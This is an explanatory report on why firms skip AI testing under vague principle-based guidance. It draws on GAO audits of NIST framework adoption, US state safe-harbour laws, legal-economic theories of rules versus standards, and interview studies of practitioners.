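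Even a well-designed survey would need to word its questions carefully. A firm that "uses" the framework may have borrowed its vocabulary for a training course. A firm that "aligns with" it has often drawn up a table matching existing policies to the subcategories, which a consultant can do in a few weeks without testing a model, whereas a firm that has run the tests can produce the scores. Southern Bank could truthfully say that it uses and aligns with the framework, and a headline about "adoption" would count it alongside Northern Bank, which has run the tests.

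### What happened with the Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has a longer record than the AI RMF. NIST published it in 2014 for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and water systems. It was voluntary and organised into functions, categories and subcategories, as the AI RMF is, but it also had officials whose job included finding out who used it. The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and assigns a lead federal agency to each. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly checked whether these agencies could measure the framework's uptake.

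In 2018, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* reported that none of the lead agencies had measured how far firms in their sectors had implemented NIST's cybersecurity framework. None of the 16 councils that coordinate the sectors had a measure of adoption either. The obstacles to adoption it listed included a lack of knowledge and skills, competing regulatory and industry requirements, and more urgent priorities. The lack of knowledge may partly reflect vague guidance, but the other two obstacles would remain even if the guidance were more precise.

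Two years later, most of the nine lead agencies still had no method for measuring adoption, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020). GAO also looked at 12 organisations and found that all were using the framework voluntarily and had seen benefits. One said it could better identify and address its cybersecurity risks. This is decent evidence that the framework can help those who use it, but not of how widely it is used, because 12 organisations willing to discuss it with auditors do not represent thousands of operators.

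GAO found that by 2022, eight years after the framework was published, agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three of the 16 sectors. They had taken initial steps in four and none in the other nine. The agencies that succeeded had surveyed their sector or done technical assessments matched to parts of the framework. The most concrete result GAO highlighted came from the Environmental Protection Agency, which found a 32 per cent increase in the use of recommended controls at 146 water utilities. But the United States has around 50,000 community water systems, and the utilities that an agency can assess are unlikely to be typical.

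The agencies struggled to measure adoption largely because they lacked authority. They could collect information from private operators only through surveys and industry groups, according to Defense One's *Agencies Must Measure Cybersecurity Improvements, Report Says* (2022). Staff time was also short, and health officials told the auditors that the pandemic and a rise in ransomware attacks had drawn attention away from this work.

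This record is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for AI RMF adoption. Even with designated agencies and repeated audits, the government could describe uptake of the older Cybersecurity Framework in only three sectors after eight years. The AI RMF has been out for less than four years, and no comparable set of agencies is responsible for counting its users.

In May 2017 President Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which required the head of every federal agency to manage cybersecurity risk using NIST's framework and to report to the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security within 90 days. The framework remained voluntary for private firms.

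The reporting duty produced figures on agencies' cybersecurity. The *Federal Cybersecurity Risk Determination Report and Action Plan* (2018) rated the programmes of 71 of 96 agencies as at risk or at high risk. Only 27 per cent of agencies said that they could detect and investigate attempts to access large volumes of data, and fewer still tested that ability every year. A year after the order, the government had almost no comparable information about most private sectors. The framework's specificity can't explain this difference in information, because agencies and firms had the same framework. There was no equivalent count from before the order, so the results do not show whether compulsion led agencies to test more, but they do show that organisations required to use a framework may still not run routine tests.

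### A survey of AI governance across industries

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,000 organisations in 20 industries and 19 regions about AI governance in general, rather than NIST's framework in particular. It covered both organisational measures, such as risk management processes, and measures applied to the AI systems themselves. Some of the results appeared in Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, which reported that organisations had fully implemented, on average, about two of the five fairness measures listed. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates the spread of AI agents and much of the current guidance. Its method is still useful, because asking about five named measures is more informative than asking whether a firm practises responsible AI.

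### State laws that reward following NIST

A legislature can give voluntary guidance some legal weight by offering a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it has taken certain steps. AI Era lists Colorado, Texas and Virginia as states with safe harbours tied to the AI RMF. Of the three, only Texas has one in force in December 2026. Virginia's governor vetoed the state's bill in March 2025, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect.

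Colorado's original AI Act would have required firms to use "reasonable care" when AI helped make important decisions about people, such as hiring. A firm could have demonstrated that care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Both the duty and this way of meeting it were vague, so the law would have given firms a stronger reason to write a programme than to run any particular test within it.

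Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act's replacement on 14 May 2026. It focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights, and will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care, the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the associated defences. In *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, Shook, Hardy & Bacon welcomes the removal of "vague standards". Legislators could have addressed the vagueness by specifying what a firm had to test, but they removed the duty and left discrimination by AI to existing law.

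The Texas law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers its own violation in certain ways, including through testing, such as adversarial testing. An internal review also qualifies if the defendant "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

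Lawyers could disagree about what that last route requires. DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance with the Profile as a safe harbour in itself. The statute's grammar points to a narrower reading, in which the firm must follow a framework and also discover the violation through its internal review. The difference matters for testing because DLA Piper's reading could protect a firm with a good programme that never found anything, while the narrower reading protects only firms that looked for problems and found one.

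Even the narrower reading gives firms only a modest incentive to test. The attorney general must give a firm 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the firm fixes the violation in that time and provides a written statement with supporting documents. A firm can therefore skip testing and fix a problem only after a complaint. If a court considers a violation impossible to cure, the penalty is between $80,000 and $200,000. For a firm that puts the chance of such a penalty at one in 100, a perfect defence against the maximum is worth $2,000, which would not pay for much testing. Continuing violations can also bring penalties of up to $40,000 a day. Thirty days at the top rate would add $1.2 million to the penalty and raise the value of the defence to $14,000.

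The incentive is even weaker for bias testing. A bias test usually reveals a difference in outcomes between groups, and under the Texas law such a difference alone does not prove intent to discriminate. A lender that finds a gap in approval rates has not necessarily found a violation, so it has little need for the defence. The discrimination section also exempts insurance services already covered by insurance discrimination law, and it treats federally insured banks as compliant if they follow banking law. Many of the firms with the most experience testing models therefore gain almost nothing from this safe harbour.

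The law does allow some verification after a complaint, when the attorney general can demand a description of the system, its known limitations and "any metrics the person uses to evaluate the performance" of it. A firm that tests its system has results to hand over, including any bad scores, while one that doesn't can reply that it uses no metrics, and the law sets no separate penalty for that answer.

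## Why might a firm skip a test that a principle calls for?

The American states that counted the health insurers that had AI principles but no bias test did not ask them why they had no test. Lawyers, economists and sociologists have studied similar behaviour for decades in fields such as aviation, finance and employment. They suggest that a firm may skip a test because it can't tell what the law requires, because testing costs more than the likely penalty, because paperwork satisfies the regulator just as well, or because it prefers not to know the result.

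### What makes a rule precise

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) divides a rule's precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings its audience shares. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real case without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the rule-maker wanted.

Diver's main example is the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose the aim is for pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of accidents they cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. Diver compared three ways to write a rule with this aim.

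| A pilot may not fly if... | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| the pilot has reached the age of 60 | Everyone reads it the same way | Grounds safe older pilots and may let some unsafe younger ones fly |
| the pilot poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Short, and close to the aim | People interpret it differently |
| the pilot's age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on match a disqualifying combination in a set of tables | Objective, and may sort pilots accurately | Hard to apply |

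Fixing the faults of one wording tends to introduce those of another. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 makes the age rule vague. A list of factors for judging "unreasonable risk" adds little clarity unless it also gives their weights, and then it starts to resemble the tables.

Diver thought researchers could measure these qualities by giving a sample of pilots some hypothetical cases. The pilots' agreement with each other would measure transparency, their agreement with the rule-maker would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. Like the age limit, the 0.80 approval ratio for lenders would probably score very well on transparency. Its congruence is more doubtful, because it fails a model that approves exactly the applicants who would repay.

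Diver argued that more precise rules usually raise compliance, because people can more easily tell whether a rule covers them and have less hope of arguing their way out of it. Beyond some point, compliance may fall again because the rules become too long and complicated to use. Diver expected precision to be most valuable where violations are easy to conceal, as with the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. A skipped AI test is also easy to conceal, because it leaves nothing an outsider would notice.

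Precise rules take a lot of work to write, partly because their authors have to agree. Diver predicted that large groups with different values would favour phrases like "unreasonable risk", which let them postpone the argument. The insurance commissioners had the same difficulty, and were still disputing the word "bias" at their last committee meeting before adopting a bulletin on AI. Vague testing guidance may therefore reflect disagreement among its authors as much as a considered view that firms need flexibility.

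### Who works out what the law requires

If a principle says a credit model must be "fair", someone has to decide what "fair" means. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes laws by when such decisions are made. Under a rule, the lawmaker decides what the law requires before anyone acts. Under a standard, which corresponds roughly to a principle-based expectation, a court or regulator decides afterwards, so everyone subject to the law has to predict the decision.

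A regulator that sets a rule in advance pays to work out what firms should do, while a standard leaves each firm to pay for that work later. Suppose a regulator could choose a sound fairness metric for £2 million, while a lender working alone would spend £50,000 on lawyers and statisticians to choose its own. With 200 lenders, the standard would cost the industry £10 million, five times what the rule would cost the regulator. With only ten lenders, the standard would cost £500,000 and the rule would be a waste of money. Rules therefore make most sense for situations that come up often.

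Some of the 200 lenders will not spend the £50,000. They will guess what the standard requires, copy a competitor, or wait until an examiner raises the question. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to follow the law when it costs less to learn what it requires, so a rule may lead to more testing even if the standard would eventually have required the same tests.

Kaplow's later restatement, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), distinguishes when a law's details are set from how detailed the law is. If an examiner decides in 2027 that a lender should have compared approval rates by sex, age and region every quarter since 2025, the requirement is very detailed, but the lender learns of it two years after the testing should have begun.

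### The firm's decision in numbers

A simple model helps to separate the effect of wording from the effect of enforcement. A firm chooses between no testing, basic testing and full testing, and wants to minimise

C + q·P·L

where C is the cost of testing, q is the chance that someone checks, P is the chance that the checker judges the testing inadequate, and L is the penalty. Suppose that no testing costs 0, basic testing 100 and full testing 400, and that the penalty is 1,000. A prescriptive rule requires full testing, so a firm that does less always fails a check and a firm that does it always passes. Under a principle such as "test your models appropriately", the outcome is less certain. The checker fails 90 per cent of firms that do nothing, 40 per cent of those that do basic testing and 10 per cent of those that do full testing.

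The table gives the firm's expected total cost, with the cheapest choice in bold.

| Testing | Rule, q = 0.5 | Principle, q = 0.5 | Rule, q = 0.1 | Principle, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 450 | **100** | **90** |
| Basic | 600 | **300** | 200 | 140 |
| Full | **400** | 450 | 400 | 410 |

If the firm has an even chance of being checked, it does full testing under the rule, at a cost of 400, and basic testing under the principle, at an expected cost of 300. If the chance is one in ten, it does no testing under either wording, so replacing the principle with the rule would not change its behavior.

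The rule does not always produce more testing. At q = 0.3, the firm under the rule compares 300 for doing nothing with 400 for full testing and does nothing. Under the principle it compares 270 for doing nothing with 220 for basic testing, and tests. The rule gives no credit for partial effort, so a firm that finds full testing too expensive has no reason to do any. With these numbers, the firm's choices fall into three ranges:

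- **q below 0.2:** no testing under either wording
- **q between 0.2 and 0.4:** no testing under the rule, basic testing under the principle
- **q above 0.4:** full testing under the rule, basic testing under the principle

The numbers are invented, so 0.2 and 0.4 are not estimates for real firms, but the general pattern doesn't depend on them. Specificity matters only when checks are likely enough, or penalties large enough, for the firm to care how a check would turn out. A larger penalty can substitute for more frequent checks, because the firm responds to q multiplied by L. At q = 0.1, the rule leads to full testing once the penalty exceeds 4,000.

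This calculation can also include the cost of working out the law, which Kaplow describes. If a firm under the principle must spend 80 on advice before it can design a basic test, it will test only if the chance of being checked is above 0.36, up from 0.2. A regulator could lower that threshold by publishing a worked example, without changing the principle or its enforcement.

The model leaves out what a firm gains from testing. An insurer that finds an inaccurate AI model early saves money, and if it expects to save 150 from a basic test that costs 100, it will test even if nobody checks. But the harm from an unfair AI model falls mostly on customers, so whether the insurer runs a bias test depends more on q, P and L.

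### When uncertainty makes firms do too much

A vague law can also push a firm into more testing than anyone intended. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out when this happens for a firm that chooses how much care to take without knowing exactly how much a court will require.

Let x be the firm's carelessness, H(x) the harm it can expect to cause, and F(x) the chance that a court will find it liable. A liable firm pays for all the harm. At x*, the level of carelessness that is best for society as a whole, the firm's gain from being slightly more careless is

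[1 − F(x*)]·H′(x*) − F′(x*)·H(x*)

where H′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of liability rise with carelessness. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that the firm expects to escape paying for, which tempts it to cut corners. The part after it is the increased risk of paying for the entire harm, including the harm that a careful firm would have caused anyway. If the total is positive, the firm does too little, and if it is negative, the firm does too much.

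Suppose that at x* the chance of liability is 0.5 and the expected harm is 1,000, and that one more unit of carelessness adds 100 to the harm. The firm expects to avoid paying for half of that increase, or 50. If the same unit raises the chance of liability by 0.02, the firm expects to pay another 20 on the original 1,000, so it gains 30 overall and under-complies. If the chance rises by 0.1, the firm expects to pay another 100, which is more than the 50 it avoids, so it does better by being more careful than it should be.

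Firms over-comply when a little more effort greatly reduces the chance of an adverse judgment and the penalty for falling just short is large. Calfee and Craswell showed that this can happen even if courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict, because the two errors do not cancel out in the firm's calculations. Fear of large losses strengthens the effect. But if a firm that falls slightly short pays only for the extra harm caused by the shortfall, an uncertain standard leads only to under-compliance.

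In the testing model, too, a vague principle can lead a firm to test more than society needs. Suppose basic testing is enough, the chance of a check is 0.5 and the penalty rises to 3,000. Under the principle, basic testing now has an expected cost of 700 and full testing 550, so the firm pays for full testing. If a rule had clearly required basic testing, the firm would have done that for 100. Firms complain most about this form of vagueness. Because uncertainty gives a firm reason to be cautious only if it could be penalized, the problem seems more likely in banking, where supervisors visit often and can impose heavy penalties, than among firms that use a voluntary framework nobody enforces.

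### Committees in place of tests

The model assumes that money spent on compliance pays for testing, but the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied employers that spent it on other things. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin but did not clearly define "discrimination". According to the summary of Edelman's 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, employers had to work out the meaning themselves and decide how to measure their own compliance.

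Employers responded to employment law by creating internal offices, policies and procedures that showed they were paying attention to it. Edelman attributed this symbolic compliance to the law's ambiguity, its focus on procedures over results, and weak enforcement. The same three conditions apply to most guidance on AI testing, and neither Edelman's account nor the AI surveys isolate vagueness as the cause.

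Employers also cared about looking legitimate. Edelman's *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) traced personnel practices in 52 organisations and found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary management harder to defend. Similarly, a firm that expects no inspection can still want an AI ethics committee because its competitors have one and its customers ask about it. Langevoort's *Cultures of Compliance* quotes a compliance officer who admitted of the firm's own programme, "We just don't know if it works," and suggests that compliance practices spread between businesses more through pressure to conform than through evidence that they work.

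The model can include symbolic compliance as a fourth option. Suppose a firm can run a paper programme, consisting of an AI policy and an annual committee meeting, at a cost of 30, and that a checker applying the principle fails half of the firms that do only this. If the chance of a check, q, is 0.5, the paper programme has an expected cost of 280, compared with 300 for basic testing. If q is 0.1, its expected cost is 80, compared with 90 for doing nothing. It has the lowest expected cost of any option when q is between about 0.08 and 0.7. Under the rule, a paper programme always fails, so it only adds 30 to the firm's costs.

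With this option, the model roughly reproduces the gap between policies and checks in the American and British surveys. Specificity then has a second role, because a precise rule makes it harder for a firm to pass off a committee as a test.

Courts can make the problem worse. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found that employers' own structures, such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, had influenced what American judges regarded as compliance in discrimination cases. They called this legal endogeneity: the organisations subject to a law help to determine its content. If inspectors come to accept committees in the same way, and fail only 30 per cent of paper programmes, then a paper programme has an expected cost of 330 even when inspection is certain, compared with 500 for either basic or full testing. More frequent inspection would then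 produce no more tests, because inspectors would still accept most paper programmes.

A structure that begins as a symbol may still do some good. A grievance office gives employees somewhere to complain, and an AI committee may eventually include someone who insists on seeing error rates. Edelman wrote in a research grant abstract that earlier work had not made clear how much these structures influenced employees to assert their rights.

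### How principles turn back into rules

Edelman's employers used the freedom that a vague law gave them, but other firms try to give that freedom up. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examined the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, which had eleven broad Principles for Businesses as well as a handbook of several thousand pages. Firms often responded to the principles by asking for more detail.

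Black attributes the demand to what she calls interpretive risk, the danger that the regulator will disagree with a firm's honest view of what a principle requires. If the regulator punishes every such mistake, firms press for clear boundaries until the principles become a system of detailed requirements. Principles that the regulator never enforces have no credibility, but heavier enforcement increases the pressure to replace them with rules. This is a problem for anyone who takes the cost model as advice to increase checks and penalties.

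The FSA's sixth principle required firms to treat their customers fairly. The FSA translated it into six goals, such as suitable advice and clear information, then published case studies and examples of good and poor practice. Its officials elaborated in speeches and policy papers, which compliance staff and lawyers searched for signs of a change in approach. Consultants sold firms ready-made systems, and Black reports anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" to buy the latest ones. Black therefore expected firms that were free to devise their own methods to end up with similar and rather cautious ones, although there was not yet detailed research inside firms to confirm this.

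Sometimes the detailed rule exists only in the regulator's practice. The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, did not specify what share of a company the public must be able to buy, but the exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10 per cent. Companies on AIM knew this because each had to retain an approved adviser who dealt with the exchange regularly. In a field with fewer such advisers, a firm could read the published principle and still not know the threshold the regulator applied.

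Some of the same conditions exist in AI testing. In October 2026 the FCA, one of the FSA's successors, published examples of good and poor practice on AI, which gave firms something to copy. If firms learn that a particular basic test always satisfies supervisors, the model's cost for that test at q = 0.5 falls from 300 to 100. More firms will then run it, and fewer will have a reason to go further, even where their systems need something different.

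Principles also work only if someone in the firm can turn them into procedures. Black cites research suggesting that compliance was the least developed part of financial institutions' internal controls. With a principle on AI testing, the hardest work, choosing the metric and the threshold, may therefore fall to a compliance department that lacks the statisticians to do it and the authority to delay a release.

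### The incentive not to look

A firm that knows exactly which test to run may still worry about what it will find. If the model fails, someone has to fix it, restrict its use or explain why the firm released it anyway. If customers later sue, a record that the firm measured a large gap between groups and carried on is worse for the firm than no record, and it can raise the penalty under laws that punish knowing violations more severely.

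Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that any test, basic or full, reveals a fault that costs 500 to fix. This adds an expected 200 to the cost of testing. At q = 0.5, the expected cost of basic testing under the principle rises from 300 to 500, so the firm does better to skip it, at an expected cost of 450. Under the rule, the expected cost of full testing rises from 400 to 600, while doing nothing still costs 500. The firm now skips the test under both wordings, and the rule leads to full testing only if the chance of a check exceeds 0.6.

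A firm benefits from not knowing about a fault only where the harm falls on somebody else. A bank loses its own money when its fraud detector fails, so it gains nothing by not looking. But if it ignores a gap in approval rates, the harm falls mostly on the applicants it wrongly turned down. Even then, ignorance is a poor defence where the law forbids a discriminatory result regardless of intent, and an examiner may treat the missing test as a failing in itself.

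A principle makes it easier for a firm to avoid finding problems without openly refusing to test. The firm can choose a metric that its model passes, test on easy cases, or, as the NIST framework allows, record that it will not measure a risk. A rule that names the test and requires a dated result removes most of these options, because a missing score is then a violation that an inspector can see. Legislators can also reduce the penalty for faults that a firm finds and fixes itself. Texas attempts this with its defence for self-discovered violations, though the defence offers little benefit to most firms.

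It is unclear how often firms skip AI tests for this reason. Firms are unlikely to volunteer it, so its absence from survey answers would be weak evidence that it is rare.

### Where rules go wrong

Detailed rules have their own problems, although these reasons for skipping tests might seem to favour them, provided that someone enforces them. If a regulator specifies the wrong test, firms can comply widely without making their systems much safer.

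Rules go out of date. A fixed set of questions that a 2023 rule required for testing chatbots would reveal little about a 2026 agent that can send emails and make purchases. Diver points out that a rule-maker can amend a rule once its faults become clear, but that doing so is expensive and society bears the losses in the meantime. With AI, developers may release several generations of models before a rule is amended.

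Rules also miss cases that rule-makers did not foresee. Black's best example is a trading strategy that five Citigroup traders in London used on European government bonds. Their program sold €12.9 billion of bonds across many markets within seconds, and the bank then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets but broke no specific rule. The FSA relied on two of its principles, one on skill, care and diligence and the other on organisation and risk management. It fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit. Black argues that the FSA could not have acted if it had only had detailed rules.

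The third complaint is box-ticking, which Schuett and colleagues list with obsolescence as a weakness of specific rules for advanced AI. A lender that must keep the ratio of women's to men's approval rates above 0.80 could discourage weaker female applicants from applying. The remaining women would have stronger finances, so the ratio would rise without the model becoming any fairer. A duty to treat applicants fairly would cover this trick because it is defined by its purpose and leaves fewer loopholes.

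The FSA made a similar case for principles, arguing that detailed rules had failed to prevent the mis-selling of financial products and had led firms to focus on the letter of the law. Its reasons deserve some weight, but Black notes that London was also competing with New York for financial business, and that principles helped it market itself as a flexible place to operate. Black's *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (2010) traces how political support for principles weakened once the financial crisis began.

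Black argues that beyond a certain point, additional rules create gaps and contradictions that leave firms less sure what applies to them. Black prefers broad principles that cover the unexpected, with detailed rules beneath them where firms need a clear instruction. For the lenders, this would mean keeping the yearly ratio as a minimum test, so that skipping it would break a rule, and adding an enforceable duty of fairness. A lender that turned women away to improve its score would breach that duty.

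The right balance between principles and rules also depends on the firm. Black draws on the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, who argued that principles suit firms that are well informed and want to comply, because a supervisor can negotiate with them about what a principle's purpose requires. Clear rules work better for firms that don't know what to do and don't care, because the supervisor can point to the text. A regulator writing one expectation for a whole industry has to deal with both kinds of firm and usually can't tell them apart in advance.

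## What do people inside firms say stops them from testing?

Missing guidance was a common complaint when the FCA consulted in April 2025 on AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI systems under real conditions while working with the regulator. According to the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), respondents lacked guidance on how to apply and measure principles such as fairness and robustness. They asked whether 90 per cent accuracy is enough or a model needs 95, and whether an AI system must match the human process it replaces or do much better. Some pointed out that there are no explicit guidelines on standard ways to validate an AI model.

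This is weaker evidence that vagueness stops firms from testing than it seems, because only 15 of the 67 responses came from regulated firms. The other 52 came from consultancies, technology suppliers, universities, trade associations and others, some of which could expect to sell the testing that clearer guidance would call for. Many respondents wanted the FCA to support industry standards, but most proposed working groups or training forums without specifying what the standards should contain.

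Many of the complaints were also about stalled projects rather than skipped tests. Firms reported that trial projects often worked technically but then stalled because of regulatory uncertainty and a shortage of skills. Some respondents said firms act cautiously when they lack clear direction. A few added that senior managers, who can be held personally accountable, did not know what would count as "reasonable steps" and feared the repercussions. A bank that shelves a model because it can't tell how much testing is enough avoids releasing it untested, so its behaviour is closer to the over-compliance that Calfee and Craswell described than to the gap between principles and tests.

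### What the banks told their other regulator

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, heard much less demand for detail. In late 2025 the Bank held three roundtables: one for challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one for the biggest global banks, and one for insurers. According to the Bank's summary (Bank of England, 2026), participants supported the principles-based approach because it left them room to innovate. Most saw no need yet for detailed guidance or rules on AI, though some asked for more modest help, such as supervisors' observations on good and bad practice.

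The two sets of answers are easier to reconcile given who gave them. Everyone at the roundtables came from a regulated firm, and several praised SS1/23, the PRA's statement on managing the risks of models. SS1/23 is more specific than the UK's five AI principles. For example, the PRA expects banks to repeat their development tests after a material change to a model, though banks choose the metric and pass mark. Participants also had a reason to praise flexibility in front of their supervisor, because asking for detailed rules could lead the supervisor to impose them.

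The PRA had meanwhile looked at how banks used that flexibility, and in October 2025 it presented its observations to chief risk officers from 21 firms (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Bank of England's slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), report that firms often tied the frequency of monitoring to a model's importance, but that their policies broadly set no quantitative limits. The PRA thought firms were monitoring AI models too rarely, and warned that six months might be too long between checks on a model that recalibrates itself. That month, heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies also discussed gaps in their own inventories, monitoring and validation at a meeting summarised by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025).

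The missing limits fit the view that vagueness is to blame, because SS1/23 let firms set the numbers and many did not. But the PRA also found that some firms' inventories listed AI models as low complexity, even though their policies classed every AI model as at least medium complexity. This does not fit that view, because the rule was clear and the firms had written it themselves.

The law firm TLT reports that the PRA and the Bank plan no new AI-specific rules for now but are keeping the position under review. The FCA has moved a little further towards detail. Participants at its earlier AI Sprint event urged it to specify minimum metrics for fairness, explainability and robustness, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. The FCA's October 2026 examples of good and poor practice, which draw partly on its supervision and on AI Live Testing, are a more modest response. A second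 group of firms began live testing in April 2026, and the FCA (2026) expects to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

### Which reasons come up most often

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, 106 of which used interviews. More than 100 of the studies reported that policies, guidelines and tools were too abstract to apply to real development work. More than 120 reported that practitioners lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 reported that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

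Abstract guidance is therefore a common complaint, but it appears in fewer studies than lack of skills or priority. These counts are of papers, not firms, so they don't show that three-quarters of companies lack skills. They cover privacy, documentation and explainability as well as testing. Interviews about a set of guidelines will also naturally produce many comments about the guidelines.

In the review's studies from 2019 to 2022, many practitioners had never tested for fairness, and those who had were often responding to a public incident or acting on their own initiative. From 2023, more practitioners described established procedures at their companies, but the complaint about abstraction persists in studies from 2024 and 2025.

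### Choosing a test and a pass mark

For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose jobs included checking whether language-model systems stereotype or demean social groups. All 12 had decided against using publicly available tests, because the tests did not fit their product or did not seem to measure what they were meant to. One had examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. The same person described getting a score and having to ask "when will this number become problematic?"

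A rule with a threshold would settle that question. But if the rule named one of the public tests, these people would have to run a test they had reason to distrust. Half of them were uncomfortable with public benchmarks altogether, because a developer may have trained the model on the test questions.

Even with a good score, a team may not know what to do next. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Many relied on "vibe checks", trying some inputs and judging the answers by feel. Others collected proper data but could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document retrieval system or the model. The researchers regard informal judgement as a sensible adaptation to unpredictable systems, and would rather help teams make it systematic than replace it. They also cite an earlier study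 at Microsoft, with 332 survey responses, in which 46.5 per cent reported choosing metrics ad hoc and only 36.3 per cent had proper evaluation mechanisms.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) draws on 26 interviews covering projects in 23 countries. Interviewees also cited unclear definitions of fairness, limited support for metrics and tight deadlines. Teams often put fairness behind model performance, delivery dates and missing features, so a clear definition would have removed only one obstacle.

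### Data that firms lack and models they did not build

A team may know which comparison to make but lack the data for it. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews held in mid-2024 with 22 people at a South American software company, whose projects included facial recognition and sign-language translation. Poor data was among their most frequent complaints, especially data with too few people from some groups. Deng and colleagues note that financial firms also face limits on collecting and using demographic data. Many American health insurers do not infer protected characteristics, so a rule that required them to compare results by race would not give them the data to do it. Such a rule would help more if it also allowed firms to collect the data or specified an acceptable way to estimate it.

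Buying a model creates a similar problem. Respondents told the FCA that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose their algorithms, known biases or margins of error, and that some update large models without the user seeing the change. At the PRA's roundtables, participants said that contract negotiations took longer because some suppliers were unfamiliar with financial regulation. Several suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for suppliers. Such standards could apply to the company that holds the information, whereas under a more detailed rule for banks, each bank would still have to obtain it by contract.

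### Skills, time and someone to do the work

A precise rule can make up for some missing expertise. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked. A rule that named the metric would prevent this, but someone would still have to prepare the data, notice when a result was misleading and explain it to the managers who decide on the release.

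Often no one is specifically responsible for testing. In a survey of 27 companies with AI products, *AlphaEval* (2026) found that 19 left testing to developers as a side task, three relied entirely on user feedback after release, and only five had dedicated testers. Some of the FCA's respondents said that firms also struggle to define who is responsible for monitoring a model once it is in use.

Developers whose main job isn't testing have to take time from other work to do it. One interviewee at the South American company described "great pressure to deliver quick results", which had weakened the team's analysis of bias. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports on a workshop at a start-up where the AI governance officer had been working alone to translate the law into technical language. In a survey afterwards, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements competed with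 product improvements for time and resources.

Deng and colleagues found that companies in regulated fields such as finance, recruitment and healthcare often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

### What happens if nobody tests

Four of the 12 practitioners whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said they had little incentive to measure stereotyping and similar harms. Practitioners seldom go further and say outright that they skip tests because they would face no consequences. Five of the 12 interviewees gave low priority to measurements they could not act on, and one explained that harms without a clear remedy were "unlikely to be useful" to measure. This may be a reasonable way to spend limited hours, but it means that firms are least likely to measure the harms they don't know how to fix.

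Practitioners told several of the researchers in Deng and colleagues' review that regulation, including regulation not yet in force, helped them win management's support. Staff at British financial firms may soon be able to cite regulation in the same way. In October 2026, lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expected the FCA to use supervision and enforcement against AI failings it had detected at more than 200 firms.

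### Which barriers would a more specific rule remove?

The table sorts the reasons by how much a rule would help if it specified the test, data, timing and threshold but changed nothing else. The frequencies come from different kinds of samples, so they show roughly how common each reason is but can't be used to rank the reasons.

| Stated reason | How often it appears | Effect of a more specific rule |
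|---|---|---|
| Unclear what counts as enough | Almost all FCA respondents; guidance too abstract in over 100 of 161 studies | Removes most of it |
| No agreed metric | All 12 of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had rejected public tests | Settles the choice, but may impose a poor test |
| Lack of skills | Over 120 of 161 studies | Removes some of it |
| Missing data on groups | Among the most frequent complaints to de Souza Santos and colleagues | Leaves it, unless the rule also provides a way to get the data |
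| Models bought from vendors | Raised consistently by FCA respondents | Leaves it, unless the rule also covers vendors |
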